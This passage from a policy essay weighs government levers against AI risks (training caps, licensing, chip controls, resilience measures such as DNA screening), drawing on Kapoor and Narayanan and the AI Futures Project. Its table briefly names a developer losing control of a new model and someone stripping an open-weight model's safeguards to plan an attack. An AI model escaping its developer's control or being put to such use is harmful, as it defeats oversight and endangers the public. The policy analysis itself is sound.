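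Kapoor and Narayanan replied in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that restrictions on access depend on a single chokepoint. Efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons had one in enriched uranium, but the main techniques for building AI are widely known, and open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. If someone discovered a much cheaper way to train models, a country that had relied on restrictions would be badly prepared. To keep the restrictions working, governments would have to keep expanding them, perhaps by licensing every capable model and restricting open-weight ones.

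They would rather strengthen whatever an attacker might target. Programs that automatically find software flaws have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders used them too, which made software safer. To guard against biological attacks, governments could improve screening of synthetic DNA orders and track dangerous materials, which would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

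This is a strong argument about misuse, but resilience is closer to an economy-wide demand than to a bounded lever. Kapoor and Narayanan want better defences for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses, and they admit that this requires many more people to act than restrictions do. They also say the American government is not very good at such work. Some measures are narrower. DNA screening, for example, applies to one kind of order and may be easier to define and check than anything in the AI rows of the table.

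Their estimate that restrictions cause only a few months' delay also assumes that the leading companies keep advancing while others copy them. An international training cap would hold back the leaders too, so followers could catch up but would need better algorithms or data to go much further. The delay could then be longer than a few months, though Finke notes that progress would continue even under a strict cap.

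Speed is another difficulty. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a forecasting group's reply to the original essay, argues that the fastest adopters will determine AI's effects. Hospitals may take years to approve a new system, but AI companies can immediately use their latest models to build better ones. If that led to a rapid jump in capability, society would have little time to become resilient. Better hospital software also wouldn't help a developer keep control of its own model.

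### Which risks each lever reaches

Much of this disagreement arises because people have different risks in mind. It helps to sort them by where they come from:

| Source of the risk | Example | What the four AI levers can do |
|---|---|---|
| A few very large training runs | A developer loses control of a new model | A cap could prevent the run, and licensing could stop or restrict it. Chip controls could hinder it in some countries. Thresholds mostly provide information. |
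| Models already released | Someone removes an open-weight model's safeguards and plans an attack with it | Licensing could restrict models that companies still host. The levers do almost nothing about weights that people have downloaded. |
| Widespread use | Lost jobs, scams, over-reliance on automated advice | Very little |

A limit on training is most useful before a dangerous model exists, though even afterward it can keep a more dangerous open-weight model from appearing the next year. Chip controls affect how many copies of a model a country can run at once, which would matter for a large automated hacking campaign but hardly at all for one person asking about a pathogen.

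Risks also move between these groups. An ability that first appears in an expensive training run may reach an open-weight model months later, and then thousands of ordinary products. A lever that works on the first group mainly delays the risks in the others. How much the delay helps depends on how people use it, so restrictions work well alongside resilience, which people can build in the extra time. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare.

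For models already in circulation, the better policy targets are often outside AI. Wang and colleagues describe a *risk chain* for biological weapons, which runs from intention and design to growing, testing and spreading a live pathogen. AI may make the early steps easier, but an attacker still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, and governments can control access to those. These controls would protect less if someone used AI to find a way to make a weapon from ingredients that nobody monitors.

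Risks from widespread use need much broader policies. The Resources essay suggests taxing AI use or capital gains, putting some of the revenue into a permanent public fund, and insuring workers against falling wages. Narayanan and Kapoor's follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, says resilience matters for these diffuse harms too. A training cap might slow job losses by keeping models from improving, but employers could still find new uses for the ones they have.
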